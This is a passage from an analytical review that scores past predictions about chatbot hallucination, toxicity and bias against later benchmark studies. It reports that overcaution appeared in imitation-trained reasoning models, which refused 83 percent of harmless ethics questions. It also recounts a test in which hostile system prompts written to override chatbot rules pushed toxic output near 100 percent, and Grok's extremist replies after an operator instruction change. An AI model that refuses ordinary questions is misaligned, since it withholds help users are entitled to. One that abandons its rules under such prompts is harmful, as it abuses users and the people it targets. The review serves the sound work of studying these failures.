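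In the same report, she allowed that developers might tune chatbots to be right more often. She went a little further in the getAbstract interview, which seems to date from the same summer. Asked whether hallucination could be fixed, she said she didn't think so, but that "certain kinds of errors" could be trained out through human feedback. She was not optimistic about how companies would do this, citing recent reporting that Google's contractors were told to judge whether an answer looked plausible and not to check the facts. She also pointed out that training ChatGPT to avoid violent and sexual material had depended on poorly paid workers in Kenya, who had to read a great deal of it.

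Her statement is therefore a mild impossibility claim, close to LeCun's "mitigated but not fixed", and sets no limit on how rare errors could become. Her mention of a mismatch makes the claim more specific, because whether a technology is mismatched depends on its use. If a chatbot answered a type of medical question with fewer errors than the doctors or reference works people would otherwise consult, it would be hard to argue that the technology did not suit that use, even if it still made some errors.

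Bender told getAbstract that chatbots' correct answers come "by chance, not by design". This is easier to defend if it means that chatbots are not designed to be correct than if it means that they only guess, since they plainly do better than guessing. Next-token prediction rewards likely text, and true statements are often likely. But this describes the first ChatGPT better than it describes models whose developers also reward them for answers that a program has verified, since in those cases the developers are aiming at correct answers.

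In a forecast that attracted less attention, Bender told O'Brien that as models improved, their remaining failures would likely be in more obscure cases, where readers would find them harder to notice. Someone could test this by showing people errors from successive models and counting how many they catch. Narayanan and Kapoor had suspected much the same. In the later experiment by Wen and colleagues, people accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF. That result is consistent with Bender's forecast, although the experiment did not test whether the errors were more obscure.

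She also guessed, while saying that she knew of no studies, that a system that is right 95 percent of the time is more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people come to trust it and stop checking. That depends on how well people check the worse system. In 100 answers, a user who trusts the better system misses all five of its errors. A wary user of the worse system would have to catch more than 45 of its 50 errors to do better, which is possible for someone who looks everything up. If the better system were right 99.9 percent of the time, the wary user would have to catch more than 99.8 percent of the worse system's errors. The argument is plausible for the error rates of 2023 but gets weaker as errors become rarer, unless the few that remain are unusually harmful.

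### Is a chatbot bullshitting when it is right?

In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in the sense defined by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Frankfurt distinguished liars, who care what the truth is because they want to hide it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. The three argued that ChatGPT is built to produce text that sounds human, that nothing in this process checks the text against the world, and that a program cannot care about anything. In *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an article for general readers in Scientific American, they wrote that ChatGPT's output is bullshit "even when it says true things".

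"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that "bullshit" is a better word than "hallucination" for the program's false statements, because the two words imply different causes. When Macbeth sees a dagger that isn't there, his eyesight, which normally works, has failed. When ChatGPT invents a court case, nothing has failed, because it produces true sentences in the same way. The paper also warns that talk of hallucination makes the program sound like a person and excuses its makers and users from responsibility.

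No error rate could refute this argument. If two chatbots were trained in the same way, and one was wrong in half its answers and the other in one in a million, Hicks, Humphries and Slater would have to call both bullshitters. They accepted that a bullshitter can be more accurate than chance. The argument gets no score under the scoring rule for these forecasts, and it should not count as a successful prediction each time a chatbot invents something.

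If a program checks a model's answers during training and rewards only the correct ones, it is no longer accurate to say that nothing in the process checks for truth. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could correctly reply that the model still doesn't care about truth, but neither does a pocket calculator, and few people would call its sums bullshit. They also made some testable claims. They wrote that attempts to fix the problem by connecting chatbots to search engines and databases had failed, and they doubted that training models to reason step by step would solve it completely.

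Their argument was still drawing replies at the end of 2025. Andrew Routledge, a political theorist at the University of Liverpool, criticized it in a journal article, *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), and in a shorter piece for Times Higher Education, *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025). He argued that we blame Frankfurt's bullshitter because he has an ulterior motive. An actor rehearsing a script is also indifferent to whether the lines are true, but nobody accuses him of bullshitting. Routledge agreed that chatbots lack understanding and produce biased and false statements. But he thought they could track the truth indirectly, just as a compass helps people find north even though it responds only to the Earth's magnetic field. For example, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the one that makes the sentence true.

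One of Routledge's readers objected that a compass points to magnetic north and becomes erratic near the geographic pole. This improves the analogy. Navigators can rely on a compass because they know where it goes wrong and by how much, but chatbot users usually don't know when the most likely answer differs from the true one. Bender, Narayanan and Kapoor had been making this practical complaint since ChatGPT's first year.

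## Did toxic output fall, and did bias fall with it?

Between 2020 and 2023, chatbots became far less likely to answer an ordinary request with abuse. They improved much less when the prompt itself was abusive, and an operator who wants abusive text can still get it. Chatbots also mostly stopped endorsing crude stereotypes, but experiments keep finding that they judge people by their dialect and name, and feedback training seems to have changed that very little.

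### How RealToxicityPrompts works

Toxicity here means rude, hateful, threatening or sexually abusive text. The standard test for it is RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues built from 100,000 sentences on web pages. They took 25,000 sentences from each of four bands, from harmless to extremely toxic, because a random sample would have contained little toxic text. Then they cut every sentence in half. About 22,000 of the first halves are toxic on their own, and 77,000 are not.

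A model receives an opening of about a dozen tokens and writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens each. A classifier scores each continuation from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or higher counts as toxic.

Researchers usually report two results. The expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for each opening, averaged over all openings. The toxicity probability is the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic. Because each opening is continued 25 times, the toxicity probability is much higher than the rate a user would encounter. If 1 percent of a model's continuations were toxic, whatever the opening, its toxicity probability would be 22 percent.

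### Weaknesses of the classifier

The classifier is Perspective API, which Bender and colleagues distrusted. Google's subsidiary Jigsaw offers it for free and trained it on comments from Wikipedia, the New York Times and other news sites. It is less accurate on machine-written text. Three of the test's creators agreed with its labels on 88 percent of web documents but only 80 percent of texts by GPT-2.

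*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied the Perspective API. The API scores a text's toxicity without information about who is speaking to whom, so it tends to flag people who reclaim a slur or argue against hate speech, and to miss hatred that a reader needs background knowledge to recognize. It also scores only the first 501 characters, which hardly matters for a 20-token continuation but could matter a lot for a chatbot's long answer.

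Text at the 0.5 threshold is less likely to be toxic than its score suggests. Gehman and colleagues treated the score as the probability that a text is toxic, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalized the scores on a collection in which half the texts were toxic. In nearly all real collections of text, the toxic share is much smaller.

The worst problem for tracking toxicity over time is that Jigsaw kept retraining the classifier without version numbers. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reported that scoring the same models at different times led to different conclusions. When researchers rescored the openings in RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way. The number of toxic openings fell by 49 percent, although the text was the same.

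Perspective API will shut down on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and nobody will be able to repeat such checks after that. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can still study how it behaved.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

In March 2023, OpenAI reported in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73 percent of the time on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 6.48 percent for GPT-3.5. OpenAI's wording suggests that these are shares of individual continuations, so they can't be compared with a toxicity probability. They also don't measure the effect of adding RLHF, because both models had been trained with it.

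*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an independent study, made a more informative comparison by testing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alongside the GPT-3 base model. It used 1,200 harmless openings and 1,200 toxic ones that were especially likely to provoke abuse. On the harmless openings, the toxicity probability was 31 percent for the largest GPT-3, 1.2 percent for GPT-3.5 and 0.3 percent for GPT-4. On the toxic openings, it was 100, 32 and 31 percent.

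These results confirm a very large drop from the base model to the chatbots, but they give much less support to OpenAI's claim of a ninefold improvement from one chatbot to the next. GPT-4 did four times better than GPT-3.5 on harmless openings, where GPT-3.5's rate was already low, and no better on toxic ones. The figure for GPT-3 also shows how unsteady the measure is, since in 2020 Gehman and colleagues had found a toxicity probability of 50 percent on harmless openings for what appears to be the same model. Wang and colleagues used fewer openings, but a more lenient classifier may explain some of the difference.

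So far the models had received a neutral system prompt, the instructions an operator gives a chatbot before the user's first message. Wang and colleagues then tried hostile ones. With a system prompt designed to override the chatbot's rules, the toxicity probability rose to 100 percent for GPT-4 and 99 percent for GPT-3.5, even on harmless openings. Both did worse than the base model without such a prompt. GPT-4's continuations were also more toxic than GPT-3.5's, perhaps because it follows instructions more precisely. Of the 33 hostile prompts the team wrote, the most effective explicitly told the model to add swear words. The classifier counts this swearing as toxic, but not every customer would consider it a fault when the operator had asked for it.

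### Open models with and without post-training

OpenAI did not release a base version of GPT-4 for outsiders to test, but some developers publish a model both before and after post-training. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026), a preprint from Delft University of Technology, compared two such pairs using the openings that Wang and colleagues had selected. The table shows the results below those for OpenAI's models, with the post-trained versions labelled "Instruct".

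| Model | Harmless openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base) | 31% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.2% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | 0.3% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 20.33% | 98.75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2.58% | 62.79% |
| Mistral 7B (base) | 21.67% | 99.50% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 4.67% | 79.26% |

The Delft percentages are probably shares of openings, as in the earlier study. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu describe them as average toxicity scores, but that can't be right, because the Llama base model's 98.75 percent on toxic openings would then exceed its expected maximum toxicity of 0.84, which is the average of the worst scores. Either way, the comparison within each pair should hold, since both models went through the same procedure.

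Llama and Mistral models show the same pattern as OpenAI's. Post-training cut toxic output on harmless openings by a factor of eight for Llama and nearly five for Mistral, but toxic output remained common on toxic openings. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and the commercial chatbots of 2026 may well do better.

Models of this size still often respond toxically to prompts that are hostile without being crude. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) tested four Instruct models on prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written sentences that mostly demean a group by implication. Between 33.7 and 39.5 percent of the responses were toxic. Yet these models were good at recognizing toxicity. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct identified every toxic sentence in a labeled set and wrongly flagged only 1.1 percent of the harmless ones.

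Zhang, Jiang and Zou used that ability to train the models further. They had each model check its own text as it wrote, rewrite anything it classified as toxic, and then learn to prefer the rewritten version. The toxic share fell from 39.5 to 20 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 33.7 to 8 percent for a smaller Llama model. The measure was again Perspective API, so some of the gain may reflect that classifier's quirks. But extra training cut the rate by about half or more without changing the architecture, which would be unexpected if the remaining toxicity were built into this kind of model.

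### Later training can undo some of the improvement

Developers now often train chatbots further to write out intermediate steps before answering, which makes them better at mathematics and programming. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared such reasoning models with ordinary Instruct models on the same 1,200 toxic openings. With a neutral system prompt, the ordinary models averaged 17.72 percent. The average was 41.93 percent for models trained to imitate written-out reasoning, 31.37 percent for those trained by reinforcement learning, and 20.28 percent for those trained on a stronger reasoning model's output.

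These percentages appear to be average classifier scores, so the first result does not mean that 42 percent of the answers were toxic. All the openings were also toxic, so the study doesn't show how the models respond to ordinary requests. But a system prompt that prohibited toxic text barely helped the imitation-trained models, which still averaged 40.89 percent, while ordinary models fell to 13.46 percent.

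The imitation-trained models were also damaged in other ways. They refused to answer 83 percent of simple, harmless questions about right and wrong, compared with 0.5 percent for the ordinary models. They are research models with at most 14 billion parameters, and a company that tests a chatbot before selling it would presumably notice such behavior. Still, the result shows that the polite behavior produced by post-training is not permanent, so a developer who trains a model for something else has to check whether it survived.

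### What the large developers now publish

Developers have largely moved on to other tests, which makes it hard to compare the newest commercial models with the 2023 figures. Kini and colleagues looked through eight sets of model reports, including those for OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and marked none of them as covering toxicity. They overlooked the toxicity figure in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, but their general point seems sound. Most of the reports covered whether models refuse dangerous requests, and about half covered stereotypes.

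OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's earlier standard safety tests as "relatively saturated", meaning that models did too well for the tests to distinguish between them. OpenAI therefore now uses difficult conversations based on real ones, chosen because its existing models did not yet handle them ideally. It reports that Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across these tests. In a separate test that combined text with images, Astra did slightly worse on hateful content, but the difference was not statistically significant.

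Developers need hard tests to find the remaining faults. But OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary traffic, and because the tests are made of cases that earlier models got wrong, they can't be used to estimate how often the chatbot will insult someone. They also measure whether an answer breaks OpenAI's policies, which is different from what Perspective API measures. Near-perfect scores on the old tests are decent evidence that toxic answers to ordinary requests are now rare, although the scores come from the company that sells the product.

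### Grok and the operator's instructions

On 8 July 2025, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler in public replies on the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic insinuations about Jewish surnames. Grok was a modern chatbot that had undergone post-training.

xAI apologized four days later. It blamed a change to the software around the bot, which it said was separate from the language model itself. For 16 hours, this change had given Grok some outdated instructions, which included being blunt, not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and matching the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said that this had led Grok to echo extremist posts, and that it had removed the instructions.

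If this account is accurate, a few sentences made a more or less presentable chatbot abusive, and deleting them reversed the change without retraining. xAI had an interest in blaming the instructions rather than its model, but the explanation fits what Wang and colleagues found when they changed GPT-4's system prompt. xAI's instructions were unusually mild, though. Wang and colleagues had to demand offensive language, whereas by the company's account nobody at xAI had asked for praise of Hitler. A chatbot with firmer training would probably have been blunt without going that far, so xAI's choices during training presumably mattered too.

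The episode is evidence against the view that post-training had permanently solved the problem of toxic output. Other companies' chatbots were answering the public that same week without praising Hitler, so it doesn't show that toxicity is beyond developers' control. Grok illustrates Birhane and Raji's point about builders' choices better than any example they had in 2022.

### How much of the fall is due to RLHF?

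Cleaner training data helps, but probably explains only a small part of the fall. *OPT (2022)*, a report on an open base model from Meta, found the model more toxic than GPT-3, and its developers suspected that unmoderated social media posts in the training data were responsible. Toxicity rates for the four plain base models in the Delft study varied from 10 to 22 percent on harmless openings, but none came close to GPT-4's 0.3 percent.

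Gehman and colleagues had tested the effect of data more directly in 2020. They trained GPT-2 further on documents that the classifier considered clean, and its toxicity probability on harmless openings fell from 48 to 23 percent. Banning a list of swear words and slurs lowered it only to 43 percent. A method that adjusted the model's internal state during generation did best, at 17 percent, but took 14 seconds per continuation instead of a fifth of a second. The team concluded that no existing method was foolproof, which was fair in 2020, before anyone had applied RLHF to a general assistant.

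Each Instruct model in the Delft study was trained from the base model it is compared with, so the comparison shows the effect of post-training as a whole, not of RLHF alone. The example answers that models first learn to imitate also matter, because people who write them for a company rarely include slurs. Mistral AI said in 2023 that it made the first version of its Instruct model by training on public collections of instructions and answers. If the Delft study used that version, the model's toxic output fell nearly fivefold without any human ratings.

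OpenAI wrote that after RLHF its models could still produce unwanted content in some cases and refuse innocent requests in others, partly because its instructions to raters had been too vague. It therefore added the rewards based on GPT-4's own grading. It did not publish the toxicity rate with and without those rewards, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of GPT-4's improvement came from them and how much from RLHF.

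Filters that block finished answers don't explain most of these results well. Researchers can run Llama and Mistral on their own computers without a company filter, and OpenAI ran its main safety tests on Astra without the additional safeguards in its products. Filters may still make a chatbot look better to its users than it does in tests.

The measured fall may be somewhat exaggerated because researchers have used Perspective API both to filter training text and to evaluate models. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used it in filtering and 61 that used it in evaluation. If developers remove text that the classifier flags and then grade the model with the same classifier, the classifier's errors exaggerate the improvement. This is a good reason to distrust small differences between models, but it is unlikely to account for a drop from 31 percent to 0.3 percent.

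### Scoring "non-toxic"

LeCun predicted that auto-regressive language models could not be made non-toxic. Wang and colleagues tested one such model, GPT-4, by having it continue 1,200 harmless openings 25 times each. It wrote at least one toxic continuation for about four of the openings, so between 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 300 of its continuations were toxic, according to a classifier that sometimes flags harmless text.

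For ordinary use, LeCun's forecast was wrong by a wide margin, even allowing for the classifier's faults, and it was already wrong when he put it on his slides in 2024. It holds only if it means that the rate would never be exactly zero, which cannot be refuted. His forecast was more defensible for users and operators who deliberately seek abusive output, though that is more a question of control than of toxicity. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar were right to distinguish accidental from deliberate abuse, but the credit they gave to RLHF probably belongs to post-training as a whole.

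### Open prejudice also fell

The simplest way to test a chatbot for prejudice is to ask whether it agrees with a prejudiced statement. Wang and colleagues wrote 1,152 prompts that applied 16 stereotypes, such as being greedy or unfit for leadership, to 24 groups of people. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly declined to agree when given a neutral system prompt, but agreed far more often when the system prompt told them to hate a particular group.

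The models were also easier to push into stereotyping on some topics than on others. It was harder to make them call a group terrorists or drug dealers than greedy or bad at leading. Wang and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had trained the models specifically on the most sensitive topics. If so, the models had not learned a general rule against stereotyping people.

Less direct questions exposed bias even without hostile instructions. In April 2023, about six weeks after GPT-4 came out, Kapoor and Narayanan published *Quantifying ChatGPT's gender bias*. They asked the models to work out whom a pronoun refers to. For example, if a lawyer hires an assistant because "she" needs help with her cases, "she" must be the lawyer. GPT-4 got 26 percent of the questions wrong when the right answer went against a gender stereotype, compared with 8 percent when it fitted one. GPT-3.5 got 34 and 12 percent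 wrong. GPT-4 made fewer mistakes of both kinds, but the ratio between them did not improve.

This confirmed Marcus's forecast about concealed bias in GPT-4, though OpenAI had just admitted that the model had "various biases" that would take time to characterize.

### Covert bias

Covert bias is unequal treatment that shows up in a model's judgments even though its explicit statements are unobjectionable. The best-known study of it is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, Nature, 2024). The researchers used about 2,000 tweets in African American English and translations of them into standard American English. One tweet begins, "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation has "I am" for "I be". Without mentioning race, the researchers asked each model what the person who said this was like, and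 compared the probabilities it assigned to various adjectives.

The researchers tested five families of models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The models associated African American English with adjectives such as "lazy" and "dirty". On the whole, these adjectives were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that experimenters had recorded from people in surveys since 1933. When asked explicitly about Black people, the newer models chose much more favorable words.

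The difference also affected the models' decisions. They assigned less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English. In hypothetical criminal trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, they convicted 68.7 percent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 percent of those who used standard English. In murder cases where the choice was between life imprisonment and death, they chose death for 27.7 percent of the first group and 22.8 percent of the second.

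Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 to see the effect of feedback training. Overt stereotypes were much weaker in GPT-3.5, but covert ones were not. The researchers concluded that feedback training hides models' racism without removing it. Larger models also tended to show less overt prejudice but more covert prejudice.

This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thinner than the evidence for the prejudice itself. OpenAI changed more than the feedback training between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so comparing the two models can't isolate its effect. The trials are also artificial. A model that has to reach a verdict from one unrelated tweet has only the tweet's style to go on, and the effect of dialect might be much smaller with a real case file. Some effect might remain, however, and a five-point difference in death sentences would be unacceptable from a judge.

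Feedback can also be expected to miss this kind of bias because a rater sees a few answers to one prompt. If a chatbot suggests that an applicant should become a cook, the suggestion may be polite and reasonable, and the rater can't know that the chatbot would have suggested a more prestigious job to the same person writing in standard English. A rater can spot a slur in a single answer, but this unfairness is visible only across many prompts. Bender and colleagues made much the same point about word filters in 2021, and it seems to apply to human raters too.

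Reducing toxicity could make covert bias worse. Gehman and colleagues noted that toxicity classifiers tend to overrate the toxicity of African American English. A developer who uses such a classifier to filter training data will remove harmless writing in that dialect, leaving the model less of it to learn from.

### Later tests of covert bias

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted a test that psychologists use on people. They gave a chatbot a list of words about, say, careers and family life, and asked it to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, beside each word. They tested eight post-trained chatbots and found widespread stereotyped associations about race, gender, religion and health. In a second test, the chatbots had to make decisions about two people at once. GPT-4, for instance, tended to recommend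 science to men and the humanities to women. Both tests force a choice between two people, so they probably reveal more bias than users would see when asking about one person.

In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested models on the same sentences in standard German and seven regional dialects. Every model associated dialect speakers with negative traits, and this bias carried over into its decisions. The bias was stronger when the prompt said that the person spoke a dialect than when the person wrote in one. This is the reverse of the result for race from Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models showed less prejudice when the group was named. Perhaps developers had trained their models to speak respectfully of Black people but had not considered speakers of German dialects. That would also explain why Wang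 and colleagues found it easier to provoke stereotypes about greed than about terrorism.

The newest results come from Kini and colleagues, who also tested their models for stereotyping, using another language model as the judge. With a neutral system prompt, ordinary Instruct models gave stereotyped answers 4.91 percent of the time, compared with 14.40 percent for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. Two of the reasoning models are versions of Qwen3 from 2025. The comparison is rough because the reasoning models had at most 4 billion parameters, while some of the Instruct models had 14 billion.

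The stereotyping rates don't follow the toxicity scores, so a developer who measured only toxicity would have picked out the wrong models as biased. The models trained to imitate reasoning had by far the highest toxicity scores, but their stereotyping rate, 4.46 percent, was no higher than that of the ordinary models. The models trained on a stronger model's output had toxicity scores nearly as low as the ordinary models' but stereotyped people twice as often, at 10.50 percent.

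### Scoring "unbiased"

Bender and colleagues predicted that language models would reproduce and even amplify the biases in their training data. The prediction that models would reproduce these biases has held up well, even for models with post-training. Hofmann and colleagues did not properly test whether models amplify them, because they compared the models' stereotypes with those of people in surveys rather than with the training text.

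The forecast was less accurate about open prejudice. Web text contains plenty of it, but a chatbot that declines to agree with a racist statement is not reproducing it. So post-training did break the link between data and output for the most noticeable kind of bias. Covert bias did not disappear along with the insults, and the ethics critics had warned against expecting it to.

Developers may be able to reduce covert bias if they aim at it. None of these critics claimed otherwise, and the experiments do not rule it out. Hofmann's pairs of tweets suggest an obvious method, which is to give a chatbot the same request in two dialects and penalize it whenever the answers differ in substance. The prejudice persisted after training in which raters judged one prompt at a time, but that is weak evidence about whether training designed to remove it would work.

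## Do chatbots still make things up, and must they?

Chatbots still make things up, but on difficult factual questions the most careful large models of late 2026 do so much less than those of 2025, mainly because they decline to answer when the older models would have guessed. The several theorems that seem to show hallucination is unavoidable either apply only to models without post-training or show only that errors can't fall to exactly zero.

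### Recall, documents and search

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. How often a chatbot produces one depends on what sources it can use. Suppose a tenant wants to know how much notice her landlord must give her. Without a search engine, a chatbot has to recall the law from its training. If she pastes in her lease, the chatbot should report what the lease says, whether or not the lease is legal. If it can search the web, it has to find the right page, judge whether the page is reliable and report it correctly. Researchers measure these abilities separately because a chatbot can be good at one and bad at another. Recall is the fairest test of the skeptics' forecasts because the answer depends on the language model alone.

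### How AA-Omniscience counts errors

The most useful series of results on recall comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. In one question, the model must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. The right answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 counts as partly correct, 28 as wrong, and a reply that the model isn't certain as an abstention. The model can't look anything up and is told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

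The test produces two main figures besides accuracy:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + abstentions)

net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. It leaves out correct answers, so it is not the share of all the model's answers that are false.

Suppose a large model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 32 wrong, and declines the other 8. Its hallucination rate is the share of the 40 questions it didn't get right that it answered wrongly, which is 32/40, or 80 percent. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, is 28. A tiny model gets 5 right and 1 wrong, and declines 94. Its hallucination rate is 1/95, or about 1 percent, and its net score is 4. Despite its much lower hallucination rate, the tiny model is almost useless because it answers so few questions.

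In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results, at 1 percent.

The net score is also flawed. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models tested at launch. Each wrong answer also cancels one right answer, which is too lenient for questions about drug doses and probably too harsh for trivia questions.

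### From GPT-5 to Gemini 4

When the test came out in November 2025, only three models got more questions right than wrong. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, tied for the best accuracy at 39 percent but had a hallucination rate of 81 percent. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, had the lowest hallucination rate, 26 percent, and an accuracy of 16 percent. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives Haiku's hallucination rate as 28 percent in one place and 26 percent in another.

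The share of all questions that a model answered wrongly is easier to interpret. GPT-5 answered about 49 percent of all questions wrongly (81 percent of the 61 percent that it didn't get right), and Haiku about 22 percent. Figures marked "~" in the table are calculated this way from rounded published figures.

| Model | Results from | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Net score |
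|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Nov 2025 | 39% | 81% | ~49% | ~−10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Nov 2025 | 16% | 26% | ~22% | ~−6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 57% | 86% | ~37% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Apr 2026 | ~46% | 36% | ~20% | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Apr 2026 | ~55% | 50% | ~22% | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Nov 2026 | 68% | ~69% | ~22% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Nov 2026 | ~59% | 11% | ~5% | 54 |

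Just before GPT-5 came out, Marcus had repeated his forecast that hallucinations would be common. He was certainly right about questions this hard, which a model got wrong about half the time.

GPT-5.5 shows how misleading the hallucination rate can be on its own. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (April 2026) reported that it had the highest accuracy of any model so far and a hallucination rate of 86 percent, slightly worse than GPT-5's. The rate was high because GPT-5.5 still guessed at nearly everything it didn't know. But it knew more of the answers than GPT-5 did, so its wrong answers fell from 49 percent of all questions to about 37 percent.

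Google's models changed much more. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Pro's hallucination rate was more than three times Haiku's. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rate was 50 percent in April 2026. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results as of 1 November 2026, the rate was 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. Most of the improvement between Gemini 3.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon came from declining to answer more often, since the share of correct answers rose only from about 55 to about 59 percent while the share of wrong ones fell from about 22 to about 5 percent.

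The two rates are not directly comparable because the questions changed between the measurements. Version 1.1, released in October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it. But the hallucination rate ignores correct answers, so removing questions that nearly every strong model got right should have little effect on it and is unlikely to explain a fall from 50 percent to 11 percent.

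The results also don't suggest that developers simply trained their models on the test. Artificial Analysis has published a tenth of the questions and keeps the rest private, and across 86 models the average net score on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points. Developers may still have trained their models to abstain on short factual questions like these, and that training might not carry over to an essay or a medical consultation.

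A model that abstains more often may also give fewer right answers. Argon had a hallucination rate of 4 percent, but it answered at most about 48 percent of the questions correctly. That limit follows from its hallucination rate and its net score, which was outside the top three and therefore at most 46. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68 percent correctly, about 9 points more than Carbon, but its share of wrong answers was also about 17 points higher. Carbon is the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

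These percentages are much higher than an ordinary user's chance of being misinformed, because Jackson and colleagues picked questions that only an expert would be likely to answer. They used GPT-5 to write the questions, mostly from sources in English-speaking countries, which may have favored some models. Still, the models had no search engine during the test, so the improvement is in the models themselves. This improvement is strong evidence against any claim that post-training cannot much reduce invented answers to short questions, though the test doesn't show how much of it came from human feedback.

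The trade-off between knowledge and caution was already visible in April 2025, when OpenAI released its reasoning model o3. According to OpenAI's system card, o3 hallucinated on 33 percent of PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, compared with 16 percent for its predecessor, o1. But o3 also got more questions right, 59 percent compared with 47. OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives 31 for o1 and 26 for o3, so the newer model was slightly worse by that measure.

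### Chatbots with something to read

Faithfulness to a supplied document should be easier to achieve, because a model's output can be checked against the document. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) found no clear statistical reason for a model to invent the contents of a supplied text, since a developer could filter out any statement the text doesn't support. They noted that OpenAI, when it introduced GPT-4, had reported a larger improvement in this kind of faithfulness than in recall. InstructGPT had already halved the rate of invented content in tasks such as summarizing.

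The standard for accuracy is also getting stricter. In a legal test that Artificial Analysis runs with the company Harvey, graders now compare each memo or disclosure schedule with the case documents. One material hallucination brings the score to zero, however good the rest of the work is.

Search engines help with facts that a model never learned, but the model still has to search for the right thing. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a programmer asking about "MCP", which in context clearly means Model Context Protocol. A model that never learned the term may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and report accurately on the wrong subject. A model that doesn't detect gaps in what it has learned may not search at all.

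When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that with web search and reasoning turned on, the model's answers to typical ChatGPT requests were about 80 percent less likely to contain a factual error than o3's. That is the company's own figure, and o3 was easy to improve on because it made factual errors unusually often.

Journalists were less impressed with chatbots' answers about the news. In a study published in October 2025 by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, staff at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. In 31 percent, the sources were missing, misleading or wrong, and 20 percent had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. The 20 percent figure is the closest to a hallucination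 rate, but it is too broad because it counts outdated information as well as invention. The broadcasters also compete with chatbots for readers, and they tested models that have since been replaced. Even so, these were working products with access to the web, and major errors in a fifth of articles would be unacceptable in a newspaper.

When users don't check a chatbot's citations, invented ones can end up in court filings. In 2023 a New York judge fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up, which the lawyers had believed were real. By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court decisions around the world involving material fabricated by AI. Better models had not eliminated the problem. The count doesn't show that chatbots were getting worse, because far more people were using them to write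 legal documents, and nobody knows how many filings contained no such errors.

### The bound for calibrated models

In "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate", Kalai and Vempala proved that, under certain conditions, a language model must hallucinate at some minimum rate. But they warned that their result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable".

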